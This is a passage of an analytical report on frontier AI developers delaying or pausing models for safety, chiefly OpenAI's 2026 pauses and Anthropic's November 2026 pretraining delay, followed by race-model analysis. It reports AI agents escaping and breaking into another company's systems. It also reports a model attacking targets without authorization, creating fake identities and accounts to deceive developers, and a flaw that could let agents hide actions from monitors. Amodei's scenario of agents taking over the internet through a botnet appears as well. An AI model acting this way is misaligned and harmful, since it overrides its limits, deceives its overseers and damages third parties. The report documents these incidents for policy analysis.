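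Anthropic's own pause that summer also reduced what OpenAI gave up by pausing. But Nolan reported that Anthropic did not announce its pause until about the start of September, so OpenAI may not have known about it when deciding to pause.

### Why OpenAI stopped

The Hugging Face incident was the main reason for the summer pause. OpenAI linked the two directly, and much of its work during the pause addressed weaknesses the incident had exposed. The escape on September 20 led to the second halt.

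OpenAI's own rules mattered more to the restrictions on Astra after August 7. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the Preparedness Framework required a slowdown until the right safeguards were in place. The framework has an exception that covers cases where rivals have already released dangerous models without comparable safeguards, and OpenAI could have used it if it thought the conditions were met. Instead, it justified the release by saying Astra's safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI was rewriting the framework at the time, but it did not weaken the rules to avoid the delay.

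Altman gave a broader reason, writing that OpenAI had always said it would act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment", according to SmarterX. The incident had given him unusually clear evidence that they were. We can't tell from this whether he would have paused training because of a worrying test result alone. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 suggests that OpenAI would at least hold back a product because of such a result, but by then it had already had two escapes.

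Government attention probably added pressure. Members of Congress were stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill in August, according to an article on Rep. Ted Lieu's website, and the Senate was investigating the Hugging Face break-in by late September. The second halt came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites. The company may have wanted to show officials that it was acting.

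But the government did not publicly order either pause, and in September Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was leading China by a lot. OpenAI did have reason to worry about such an order, because the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw its best models in June. Even so, OpenAI's own security failures explain the timing of the pauses better than anything the government did.

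### Credit and doubts

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, called the summer pause a positive sign and a possible guide for handling future safety concerns, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thought OpenAI was making a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models, but argued that more of its researchers would have left without a pause. If he is right, OpenAI had a commercial reason to be careful, because it needed those researchers to build its products.

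Several senior people had already left OpenAI, including Johannes Heidecke, who had defended its faster testing in 2025; Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics; and Joshua Achiam and Sandhini Agarwal, who had each led safety-related teams. Their departures left OpenAI with fewer experienced people to decide when training could safely resume, though they do not prove that it was neglecting safety.

In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) gave OpenAI "a fair bit of credit" for the cancellation. He expected people to dismiss it as a publicity stunt, but pointed out that investors had begun to react badly to news about unsafe models. His main objection was that OpenAI should not decide whether its own models are safe enough to release. A company that makes money from having the best model has a reason to judge it leniently, and OpenAI's competitors might not make the same choice.

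He had recent evidence that OpenAI's judgment could be wrong. OpenAI had called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model before releasing it, but the UK's AI Security Institute reported on September 28 that Astra had carried out unauthorized attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Astra created fake identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. It often seemed to know it was in a simulation, but the institute's Robert Kirk said the model also attacked targets it had stated were real.

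The two sets of tests covered different situations, so OpenAI's tests could have missed this behaviour even if their results were accurate. The institute published its findings 25 days after the release.

Outsiders also had limited means of checking the repairs. METR and Redwood Research, another organization that evaluates AI safety, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review in 2026. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards. METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes when they published their findings on October 22, three weeks after training had resumed.

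## Anthropic's delayed training run of November 2026

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, and said that no incident had prompted the delay. OpenAI, by contrast, stopped training in 2026 because its models had escaped. Anthropic seemed to be ahead at the time, since Claude Fable 5.2 had set a new record on Epoch AI's index three weeks earlier. The lead-preservation argument predicts that a leader in this position will delay, so it matters how much Anthropic really gave up by doing so.

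### From August to November

In its Risk Report of August 2026, Anthropic said it did not need to pause as long as it followed its safeguards. On September 2, Nolan reported that the company had nevertheless paused some training for several weeks and moved engineers to security work.

Amodei's first essay on pacing followed about ten days later. He was worried about both the faster progress since the summer and the Hugging Face incident. He thought that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents that was just as misaligned but more capable could use a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Amodei wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic, and that every developer should act as if the OpenAI incident had been its own.

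In September, Amodei argued for a slower pace across the industry and proposed three steps: embedded evaluators at each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. He said that pacing did not mean halting training. The second step would include limits on the rate of progress, and he thought companies would need the government's help with it because some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step and did not set a slower pace for itself.

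Altman agreed that developers needed to pace the frontier and said OpenAI had been discussing it for weeks. He promised in a reply to admit evaluators too. Manton Reece quoted the reply in a blog post also called *Pacing the Frontier*.

In his November essay, Amodei proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a power to hold back models whose safety has not kept up with their abilities. He presented Anthropic's measures as first steps toward following such a law voluntarily. The company had decided that the next generation of models required better alignment and security than it had at the time. This position is more cautious than the August report's, though it does not strictly contradict the report, which mostly concerned models that already existed.

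### What Anthropic changed

The fullest list of the measures is in Rojas (2026), *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

| Area | Measure | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | The next model's run starts at least six weeks late, in January instead of November | Smaller-scale research continues |
| Staff | More than 100 technical employees move to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, after dozens in earlier months | The size of their old teams is not public |
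| Release | No general release of new frontier models until the classifiers that catch misuse improve | Existing models stay on sale |
| Internal deployment | One frontier model gets only limited use inside the company until it has had more testing | Applies to one model |
| Waiting period | No use of a new frontier model to improve later models for 14 days after training | An experiment, covering only models that advance the frontier |

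If the pretraining delay is exactly six weeks, Anthropic must have planned to start between November 20 and 30, because any earlier date would put the new start in December rather than January. Most of the delay therefore lay ahead when Amodei announced it, and in early December nobody could judge how well the company was using the time. Amodei said Anthropic would extend the delay if its progress on safety and security was not good enough by January.

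The pause on releases probably cost Anthropic little at first. It had launched Claude Opus 5.5 in September, Haiku 5.5 in October, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, so it had plenty of new products to sell. The cost will grow once another model is ready, and Anthropic will decide how long to bear it, since it judges when its classifiers are good enough.

The staff moves may matter more than the delayed run, because they would keep slowing research after the run had started. The employees who moved came from the teams working on reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running trained models efficiently), whereas the 150 or so engineers Nolan wrote about had worked on products. Suppose the three teams had 1,000 people and their work slows in proportion to the number who leave. Losing 100 people would then slow research by a tenth, which is 0.1 × 365 = 36.5 days of research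 lost in a year. The team size is invented, and AI now does a growing share of the work, so the real loss could be much smaller.

Limiting one model's internal use also goes further than the 24-hour review that Anthropic held for Mythos Preview in February.

### How much of the lead six weeks is

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" given how close the companies are, in a passage reproduced by StanislavKrym. If Anthropic was three months ahead, or about 91 days, the delay would use up nearly half of its lead:

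42 / 91 = 46%

The share of the lead over Chinese developers is smaller, at 23 percent if that lead is six months and 12 percent if it is a year.

These are upper limits, because they are calculated as if Anthropic made no progress during the six-week delay. Amodei wrote in a footnote that smaller-scale research would let Anthropic make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time. If it made up a third, the loss would be 28 days, or 31 percent of a three-month lead. Anthropic might also shorten the later stages of training, in which case customers would get the model less than six weeks late.

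Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, pointed out that safety problems had slowed OpenAI by about the same amount that autumn. The two companies stopped different kinds of work, so the lost days are not equivalent. Still, Anthropic may have lost little ground to OpenAI over the whole period, and both would have lost ground to Google and the Chinese developers.

Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent, to $98.85, in early trading on the day it announced the delay, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. The rise suggests that investors did not see the delay as a serious threat to the company's position, though share prices reflect many things, and some investors may have welcomed the prospect of fewer accidents.

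### Why the modelled effect is two to three days

Lifland reported a median delay to dangerous capabilities of two to three days, which is only 5 to 7 percent of the six weeks. The figure comes from a model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

The group's model simulates a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Postponing one pretraining run leaves most of this loop intact. Researchers keep testing ideas with the models they have, and the run that starts in January can use whatever they learn in December. The company mainly loses the extra help the new model would have given its researchers during the delay, and the previous model is a fairly good substitute.

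Lifland's estimate seems to conflict with Amodei's statement that Anthropic can make up far less than all of the delay, but the two may concern different things. Amodei was writing about a particular model, which could well be a month late. Lifland was estimating when capabilities will arrive that may be several models away, and by then Anthropic will have benefited from the research it did during the delay.

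Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low. It also covers only the pretraining delay, so it leaves out the research that Anthropic loses by moving more than 100 people. The date when dangerous capabilities arrive is also a poor measure of some benefits. Anthropic wanted the time mainly to improve its models' alignment and protect their weights, the numbers that a thief would need to run a copy. Better protection could prevent a theft even if the capabilities arrive no later.

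The modelling, however, matches the worked example on research speed. Anthropic's delay is good evidence that it was willing to release a product later, but much weaker evidence that it was willing to reach dangerous capabilities later.

### Waiting periods of 14 and 60 days

Amodei proposed a different measure to slow the feedback loop: a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. A qualified agency could lengthen the period. He wants to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors without human intervention or understanding. Anthropic's own waiting period is 14 days, though Amodei said it could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

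A waiting period affects every new frontier model, so its effects add up, unlike those of a single late run. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence. Lifland gave estimates for two earlier milestones: an AI that matches the best human AI researchers and can fully automate their work, and an AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work.

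| Waiting period | Delay to automated AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automated white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 months | 126 days |
| 90 days | about 2 months | about 5 months | not estimated |

Lifland gave the figures for 60 and 90 days as ranges, and the table assigns the lower end to the shorter period. The two sets of estimates are consistent, because later milestones come after more generations of AI models, each of them delayed, so the total delay is longer. But they don't independently confirm each other, because both come from the same model and would share any mistake in it.

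The delays are short because, as Gould and Bostock explain, research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. If better models doubled the speed of research every 120 days, a company limited to models 14 days old would work at 2^(−14/120) = 0.92 of the speed it could otherwise reach. With models 60 days old, it would work at 2^(−60/120) = 0.71 of that speed. The doubling time is invented, but the example shows why a short wait slows research only slightly, and why the same wait slows it more when progress is faster, since the older model is then further behind.

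Lifland described his figures for the 60-to-90-day period as medians of wide distributions, with high uncertainty. They also generously assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement. Anthropic's promise covers only models that advance the frontier of capabilities, and the company would have to decide which ones do. A developer that released many small improvements might rarely have to wait. The 14-day estimates also assume that the period stays in force throughout the rapid phase of progress, but Anthropic has adopted it as an experiment.

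The estimated delays help explain why Amodei wants a law for the longer period. If Anthropic waited 60 days each time and its rivals did not, it would reach superintelligence 126 days later than otherwise, which is more than a three-month lead. Waiting 14 days each time would delay it by 37 days, or 41 percent of that lead. On these estimates, Anthropic could adopt the shorter wait alone without risking first place, but not the longer one.

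Whether it should take that risk anyway is where critics disagree with the company most.

### Critics who wanted more

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculated that the waiting period would gain humanity 6 × 14 = 84 days. He assumed that Anthropic would build six more generations of Claude before it could no longer stop its AI, and that all progress would cease during each 14-day wait. His figure is more than twice Gould and Bostock's because in their model research continues during the wait. Häggström chose his assumptions to favor Anthropic and still found the result hopelessly inadequate.

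He also rejects the condition attached to the longer wait. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay or avoid that, whatever its competitors do. On that view, Anthropic would have to stop on its own and use its decision to raise the alarm.

Dearnaley defended Anthropic's refusal to do this. He argued that stopping alone is a bad bet for a company that thinks there is an 80 percent chance that things go well if it gets there first and only a 60 percent chance if anyone else does. The argument depends heavily on the gap between those two numbers. Dearnaley made them up for the example, and every leading developer has reason to overestimate its own chance of a good outcome. The argument also leaves out the possibility that a leader's decision to stop would persuade others to slow down. Amodei relies on that kind of influence when he says that Anthropic's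 good practices spread to its rivals.

Amodei thinks stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes his promise that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. This promise does not depend on competitors, but it does depend on Anthropic's own judgment of whether it can build AI safely, and the company has a great deal of money at stake in that judgment.

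Lifland welcomed the November essay as a step in the right direction and thought the 14-day period worthwhile, partly as practice. He disagrees mainly about how much time the world needs. In September, Amodei had hoped that pacing might gain "an extra year or two". Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so no American company or group of companies could gain enough time without an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate an agreement. If negotiations failed, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing to China.

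Even Amodei's smaller goal is far off, according to the published estimates. A 60-day waiting period would gain about a third of a year. Gould and Bostock concluded that his proposals in their current form would not gain the year or two he wanted.

Mowshowitz traced the disagreement to different views of the problem. Mowshowitz argued that Amodei must believe competent work and moderate caution can make the risks acceptable, since nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy. Six weeks of better security and alignment work will seem sensible to someone who shares that belief, but trivial to someone who thinks nobody yet knows how to control superintelligence. Mowshowitz agreed with Amodei that the United States is far enough ahead of China to take reasonable precautions.

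Karpf had objected to Amodei's whole approach in September. He agreed that commercial incentives could cause a race to the bottom, but argued that Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest could not be aligned, so the public could not rely on the industry to restrain itself. Anthropic's share sale went ahead on schedule and raised $81 billion, the largest such sale on record. The shares began trading on November 19, eleven days before Amodei announced the training delay. Anthropic delayed a model but not the sale, which fits Karpf's criticism. Because the announcement came after the sale, it can't have been meant to attract buyers for the offering, and the company had a lot of new money to support it during the delay.

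### A pause or a normal gap between runs

Archimedes, a second commenter on StanislavKrym's post, suspected that Anthropic gave up nothing by delaying, because it might have just finished pretraining a group of models and already been planning to spend its time and computing power on their later training.

The dates make this plausible. Developers don't pretrain their largest models continuously, and they can use computers freed by a late run for reinforcement learning, experiments or serving customers. Anthropic could also have had undisclosed technical reasons for starting in January.

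Others on the forum thought a fake pause was unlikely. Jacob Young expected an employee to expose it, because Amodei had made the claim so publicly. A commenter called Afterimage argued that faking a pause would lose Anthropic trust for very little gain, and that deception would make sense only within months of superintelligence. Dearnaley pointed to the other sacrifices, especially the transfer of researchers.

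These replies are fairly convincing against outright deception, but Archimedes' suspicion could still be partly right. Anthropic may have planned a run for November, postponed it for safety, and still found good uses for the computers. It would then have given up little, even though its announcement was true. The transfer of staff is harder to explain as part of a normal cycle, because the company would want its pretraining and reinforcement learning experts working on the next model in either case.

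METR's evaluators, who had been embedded at Anthropic since October, could help settle whether the delay was an ordinary gap between runs. They may have been able to see whether the company had scheduled a run for November and what it used the computers for instead. If Anthropic extends the delay in January while a rival is catching up, that would also be hard to explain as an ordinary gap.

### "Substantial chunks of our commercial lead"

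Amodei thought Anthropic had given up revenue or part of its lead "at many points", so he did not present the delay as a departure from the company's past behavior.

The claim about revenue is easy to believe, because Anthropic held back both the first Claude and Mythos Preview when it might have sold them. The claim about its lead has less support, because the size of its commercial lead is unknown in both cases. The delay of Claude 3.7 Sonnet lasted only days. Two good examples in about four years, plus the November delay, are somewhat fewer than "many points" suggests, although the company may have kept others private.

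All the clear examples before summer 2026 also concern products. There is little public evidence that Anthropic slowed its research before then, and it still had the top public model in November 2026.

Mowshowitz has had a mixed view of Anthropic's record since at least October, when he discussed the company's leaked draft of an AI bill in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). He thought the draft was not clearly better than no law because it would have overridden so much state regulation.

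In November, Amodei wrote that any federal law should mostly set a minimum and leave states free to go further, and Mowshowitz strongly agreed. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Altman and Brockman published an essay the same day as Amodei's, proposing shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. A binding law would make such limits less of a disadvantage for the leader, because its competitors would have to slow down too.

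## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Between 2019 and December 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google delayed a model or some training at least twelve times for reasons that included safety. The table also includes two launches that OpenAI did not delay, because a list of delays alone would make developers look more careful than they are. It leaves out two delays in summer 2026 that came from the US government: the withdrawal of Fable 5, and the limited preview of GPT-5.6, which ended with a public launch on July 9, according to *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026).

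| Case | Estimated lead | Delay | What waited | Trigger | Use of the time | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (OpenAI, 2019) | About 6 months before others copied it | 264 days | Release | Fear of misuse | Misuse studies, a detector | End of the planned stages |
| LaMDA (Google, 2021–23) | Ahead of public chatbots, size unknown | 22 months | Release | Safety and reputation | Some safety work, little public record | ChatGPT |
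| First Claude (Anthropic, 2022–23) | Ahead of public models, size unknown | 9–12 months | Release | Fear of speeding up a race | Safety research | Smaller gap, after ChatGPT |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI, 2022–23) | About 16 months | 4–7 months | Release | Planned safety work | Outside testing, retraining | End of testing |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI, 2024) | Shrinking | None | Nothing | None | One week of tests | Launch date set in advance |
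| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic, 2025) | None clear | Days | Release | Warning about biological weapons | More tests | Reassuring results |
| o3 (OpenAI, 2025) | None clear | None | Nothing | None | Days of testing for some testers | Planned launch |
| Mythos Preview (Anthropic, 2026) | About 4 months in hacking | 63 days | General release | Hacking ability | Software repairs, classifiers | New safeguards |
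| OpenAI training (summer 2026) | None clear | 2 weeks to 39 days | Reinforcement learning | Hugging Face break-in | Security, monitoring | OpenAI's own review |
| Anthropic training (summer 2026) | None clear | Several weeks | Some training | Hacking by AI agents | Security | Not public |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI, 2026) | None clear | Up to 27 days | Release, some development | Critical threshold | Safeguards | OpenAI judged them sufficient |
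| OpenAI training (September 2026) | None clear | 6–11 days | Training, evaluations, tool use | Second escape | Attacks on its own defences | Repairs |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI, 2026) | None clear | Cancelled | Release | Poor alignment results | Correcting the faults | GPT-6.2 replaced it |
| Anthropic pretraining (November 2026) | A few months | At least 6 weeks | Pretraining | None, a higher standard | Alignment, security | Due to end in January |

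### Releases wait more readily than research

All six delays that began before summer 2026 held up a release, and there is little sign that any of them slowed research. Companies have paused training only since then. The longest release delay lasted 22 months, while the longest known delay to training, Anthropic's in November, is due to last at least six weeks.

Part of this difference could be only apparent, because release dates are public but outsiders learn of a training pause only if someone mentions it. But there were probably few hidden pauses, since a company that had stopped training for safety in 2021 or 2024 would have had good reason to say so, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026.

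Companies have restricted their own use of new models even less. The main exceptions are OpenAI's pause of some Astra work in August and Anthropic's limits on one model in November. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine developers, found that only OpenAI had disclosed how its outside testing related to internal deployment. OpenAI said outsiders finished testing only "after some period of broad internal use".

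The precautions are similarly split in what they protect against. According to a May 2026 headline in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating. Holding back a release mostly helps prevent misuse.

### What starts and ends a delay

The four delays before 2025 began with a general worry or a plan. Of the eight since, three followed an incident and four followed test results. The eighth, Anthropic's November delay, followed neither. A specific warning has therefore become the usual trigger. Only two of the four test results involved a written rule: the biological weapons standard for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the Critical threshold for Astra.

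No company delayed a model simply because it was ahead. This doesn't refute the lead-preservation argument, which is that a lead lets a company delay without falling behind. Companies have generally waited longer when they had a lead. Developers that were clearly ahead held models back for months, while those with no clear lead waited between zero and about six weeks.

For three cases there is a rough estimate of how much of its lead the company gave up. It is 25 to 44 percent for GPT-4 and about half for Mythos Preview. For Anthropic's November delay, six weeks would be 46 percent of a three-month lead if the company made no progress in the meantime, and the share grows if the delay lasts longer. These shares are similar, but the estimates are so rough that this may be a coincidence.

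The longest delays also come from the years before ChatGPT, when developers had few chatbot customers to lose, so we can't tell how much of the waiting came from having a lead rather than from having little to sell. Mythos Preview is the best evidence that a lead contributed, because Anthropic held the model back when the company had a large business and strong competitors.

A rival's launch ended only two of the waits, LaMDA's and the first Claude's, and it was the same launch both times. OpenAI kept to its schedule for GPT-2 after others had copied the model, and it released GPT-4 while it was still ahead. Since 2025, delays have mostly ended when the company decided that its tests or repairs were good enough. OpenAI could hardly have prepared GPT-6 Astra's launch and safeguards in response to Claude Fable 5.1, which came out only about two days earlier.

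Rivals seem to matter more before a delay starts. OpenAI rushed out ChatGPT because it feared that others would launch first, and its testers said competition was the reason they had only a few days to test o3.

### More delays and weaker promises in 2026

Developers held back much more often in 2026, but the public was no safer if the risk grew faster than the precautions. Seven of the twelve delays began that year, including every pause in training. The models had also become more dangerous by then, four of the seven delays lasted less than six weeks, and some outside testers had less time than before.

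Over the same period, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own when a model approached a danger threshold, the Future of Life Institute reported in July. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented this as a sign that the voluntary system was weakening before governments had a lasting alternative.

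Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind had all endorsed the option of a slowdown by then. The institute objected that they would stop only if several companies in several countries stopped together on terms everyone could verify, and that none had promised to go first. By early September, OpenAI and Anthropic had each paused some training without any such agreement. In 2026 the two companies took more action than before despite promising less, but that action was far smaller than the general pause they had been discussing.

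### Leaders and followers

A leader's caution protects the public only until a less careful company offers the same ability. Open-weight models are roughly three to seven months behind, so after that the public's protection depends on what the trailing companies do.

The *AI Safety Index* is the broadest comparison of the two groups. The institute collected evidence on 37 indicators from public documents and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, though not every expert graded every area. They used absolute standards and chose their own weights for the indicators. The institute averaged their grades for each area, then averaged the six areas to get an overall score from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+). The table gives three of the areas, including "existential safety", which covers preparation for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

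| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (D-) | F | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D-) | F | D- | F |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | F | F | F |
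| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | F | F | F |

The three companies that usually have the best models also have the best grades, as we would expect if a lead made caution easier. But none of the 37 indicators measures how long a company held back a model. Ten concern information sharing, and one of those is whether the company answered the institute's survey. The four companies that did not answer have the four lowest scores. The institute acknowledges that it is hard to tell poor safety work from poor disclosure, so the gap in safety work may be smaller than the gap in grades.

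There probably is a gap, though. The *International AI Safety Report* counted at least 12 companies with safety frameworks in 2025, more than double the number a year earlier, but Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral still had not published one by June 2026. The gap also widened slightly in the preceding six months. Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek received lower grades than in the winter edition, as did OpenAI, and only Meta improved. Some of the change may come from the method, because the institute had added two indicators, on military use and serious incidents.

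The Index covers evidence up to June 3, 2026, before Fable 5 launched and before either company paused training, so it can't show whether the companies that weakened their pledges became less careful in practice.

#### Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4

Google's launch of Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 shows that a company at the top of the benchmarks may still be in a hurry. Google said the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", as Fortune (2025) reported. It released the model without a safety report, though it had promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to report publicly on its models' capabilities and risks.

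Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March, followed by a six-page model card three weeks later and a longer report in late June, according to Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*. Google called the March version a preview, and its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) explains that the company publishes one detailed report per model family, after general availability. Under this policy, the public could use the model for about three months before they could read the full report. In August, 60 British lawmakers accused Google of breaking its promise and asked it to count a model as deployed once the public can use it.

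A developer that publishes its report late may still have tested the model on time. Google said that Gemini 2.5 had undergone rigorous checks, including by the UK's AI Security Institute. But Google had told Time magazine that it gave the institute the model only after the March release, when the results could no longer delay the launch.

xAI released Grok 4 on July 9, 2025 with no safety report at all, although it had made the same promise in Seoul. The model went straight to the top of Artificial Analysis's ranking, according to eWeek's *Everything to Know About Grok 4*, so xAI was briefly a leader by that measure. Its safety adviser, Dan Hendrycks, said it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities but gave no results, as Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, described. The first card, xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), is dated August 20, six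 weeks after the launch.

Microsoft says in *Grok 4*, a page for its cloud customers, that it found xAI's model less aligned than the others it had evaluated and offered in the same way, with lower scores on safety and jailbreak tests. xAI has since done somewhat better. Its *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) describes testing before release, but the panel for the Index found no procedure at xAI that connected a dangerous test result to a decision about release.

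The Grok 4 launch is a small but useful test of the lead-preservation argument, because xAI reached first place without having been especially careful beforehand. It did not wait once it was ahead, though it may not have had time to, since a lead on one ranking can disappear in weeks.

#### Chinese developers

The Chinese companies in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* rely mostly on their government to set the rules. One reviewer called this "complete passivity" as a strategy for very advanced AI. Z.ai (Zhipu) was the only Chinese company to have signed the Seoul commitments by January 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). But reviewers for the Index's winter edition (2025) praised several practices that Chinese regulation had brought about, and China's binding rules include requirements to label AI content and report incidents.

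State-linked researchers also test the models. In July 2025, the research institute CAICT published results for 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu and rated nine of them medium risk. ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, notes that CAICT anonymizes most of its results, so outsiders often can't tell which company needs to improve.

Moonshot AI, which the Index leaves out, removed hacking-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing the model's weights. The model scored 81.0 percent on Moonshot's hacking test, compared with 90.5 percent for a similar version without the precautions, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). Moonshot said it did not want to release weights that "would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

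A company that is behind can keep that promise easily, since its models rarely extend the frontier. Moonshot had no lead, but it still gave up 9.5 points of performance that it could have advertised. Its motives may have been mixed, because China had proposed export controls on some AI hacking tools a week earlier. The precaution was also limited, since the new model still beat its predecessor at hacking and anyone with the weights can train it further.

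### Weaknesses of the comparison

Twelve delays are too few for statistical analysis, and they are not independent. Eleven come from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose leaders know each other and read each other's announcements. At least two of the 2026 pauses followed a run of hacking by AI agents that summer, and almost all the evidence about training comes from the same summer.

The lengths of the leads are also uncertain enough to change the result. Anthropic's 63-day wait with Mythos Preview would be all of a two-month lead but only about a quarter of an eight-month one.

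The public record overrepresents restraint, because companies announce their own pauses, while evidence of haste mostly comes later from employees, who are often unnamed. The Washington Post reported on GPT-4o's week of tests two months after the launch, and about a year and a half passed before The New York Times reported the claim that Microsoft had tried out GPT-4 in India without approval. The record for 2026 will therefore probably look somewhat worse in a few years. Companies may also have kept some delays private, but they have less reason to hide delays than haste.

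Even if leads and caution always occurred together, that would not show that one causes the other. A rich company can afford both more computers and more safety staff, and a careful company may attract researchers who build better models. Comparing a company with its own past avoids some of this problem. Google loosened its standards within weeks of ChatGPT ending the lead it had held with unreleased models, and OpenAI shortened its testing as its rivals caught up. Both changes fit the idea that a lead helps a company be cautious. But OpenAI paused training in 2026 without a clear lead, after its models had broken into another company's systems.

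## Why developers tend to spend a lead on speed

One well-known model of an AI race predicts that a leader will use its whole lead for caution. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins.

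The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much the team dislikes losing. Enmity ranges from 0, where the team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only by setting its own safety just below *s* − Δ, so winning is worth about *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The follower therefore lets the leader win if

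*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ / *e*

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses *s* = Δ / *e*, or complete safety if Δ is at least *e*.

If the gap is 0.3 and enmity is 0.6, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5, which leaves an even chance of disaster. If it chose 0.6, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.3, which is better for the follower than the 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 it would get by losing. The leader could choose complete safety and still win if the gap were twice as large or enmity half as strong.

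The follower's safety in this example is 0.2, so the leader is safer by 0.3, which is its entire lead. It makes this choice because a wide victory is worth no more than a narrow one and a disaster would destroy everything it hoped to gain. A real developer profits from a wider margin and would suffer only part of the harm from a disaster.

### When the leader can't see its lead

The leader in this example also knows exactly how far ahead it is. Armstrong and colleagues found, surprisingly, that such knowledge can make a race more dangerous. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2, their equations give these chances of disaster:

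| What the teams know | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 33% |
| Both capabilities | 42% |

When both teams can see that the race is close, both cut corners.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, showed that the result depends on how much luck matters. In their version, a higher score only makes winning more likely:

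P(win) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × *d*))

Here *d* is the lead in score and *m* is decisiveness, or how reliably a team with a small lead wins. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55 percent chance of winning if *m* is 1, 77 percent if *m* is 6 and 98 percent if *m* is 20. When decisiveness is high, knowing a rival's strength can make the race more dangerous, as in the earlier model. When decisiveness is lower, this knowledge makes the race safer, because teams that are far apart learn that they can relax, and teams that are close gain too little by cutting corners.

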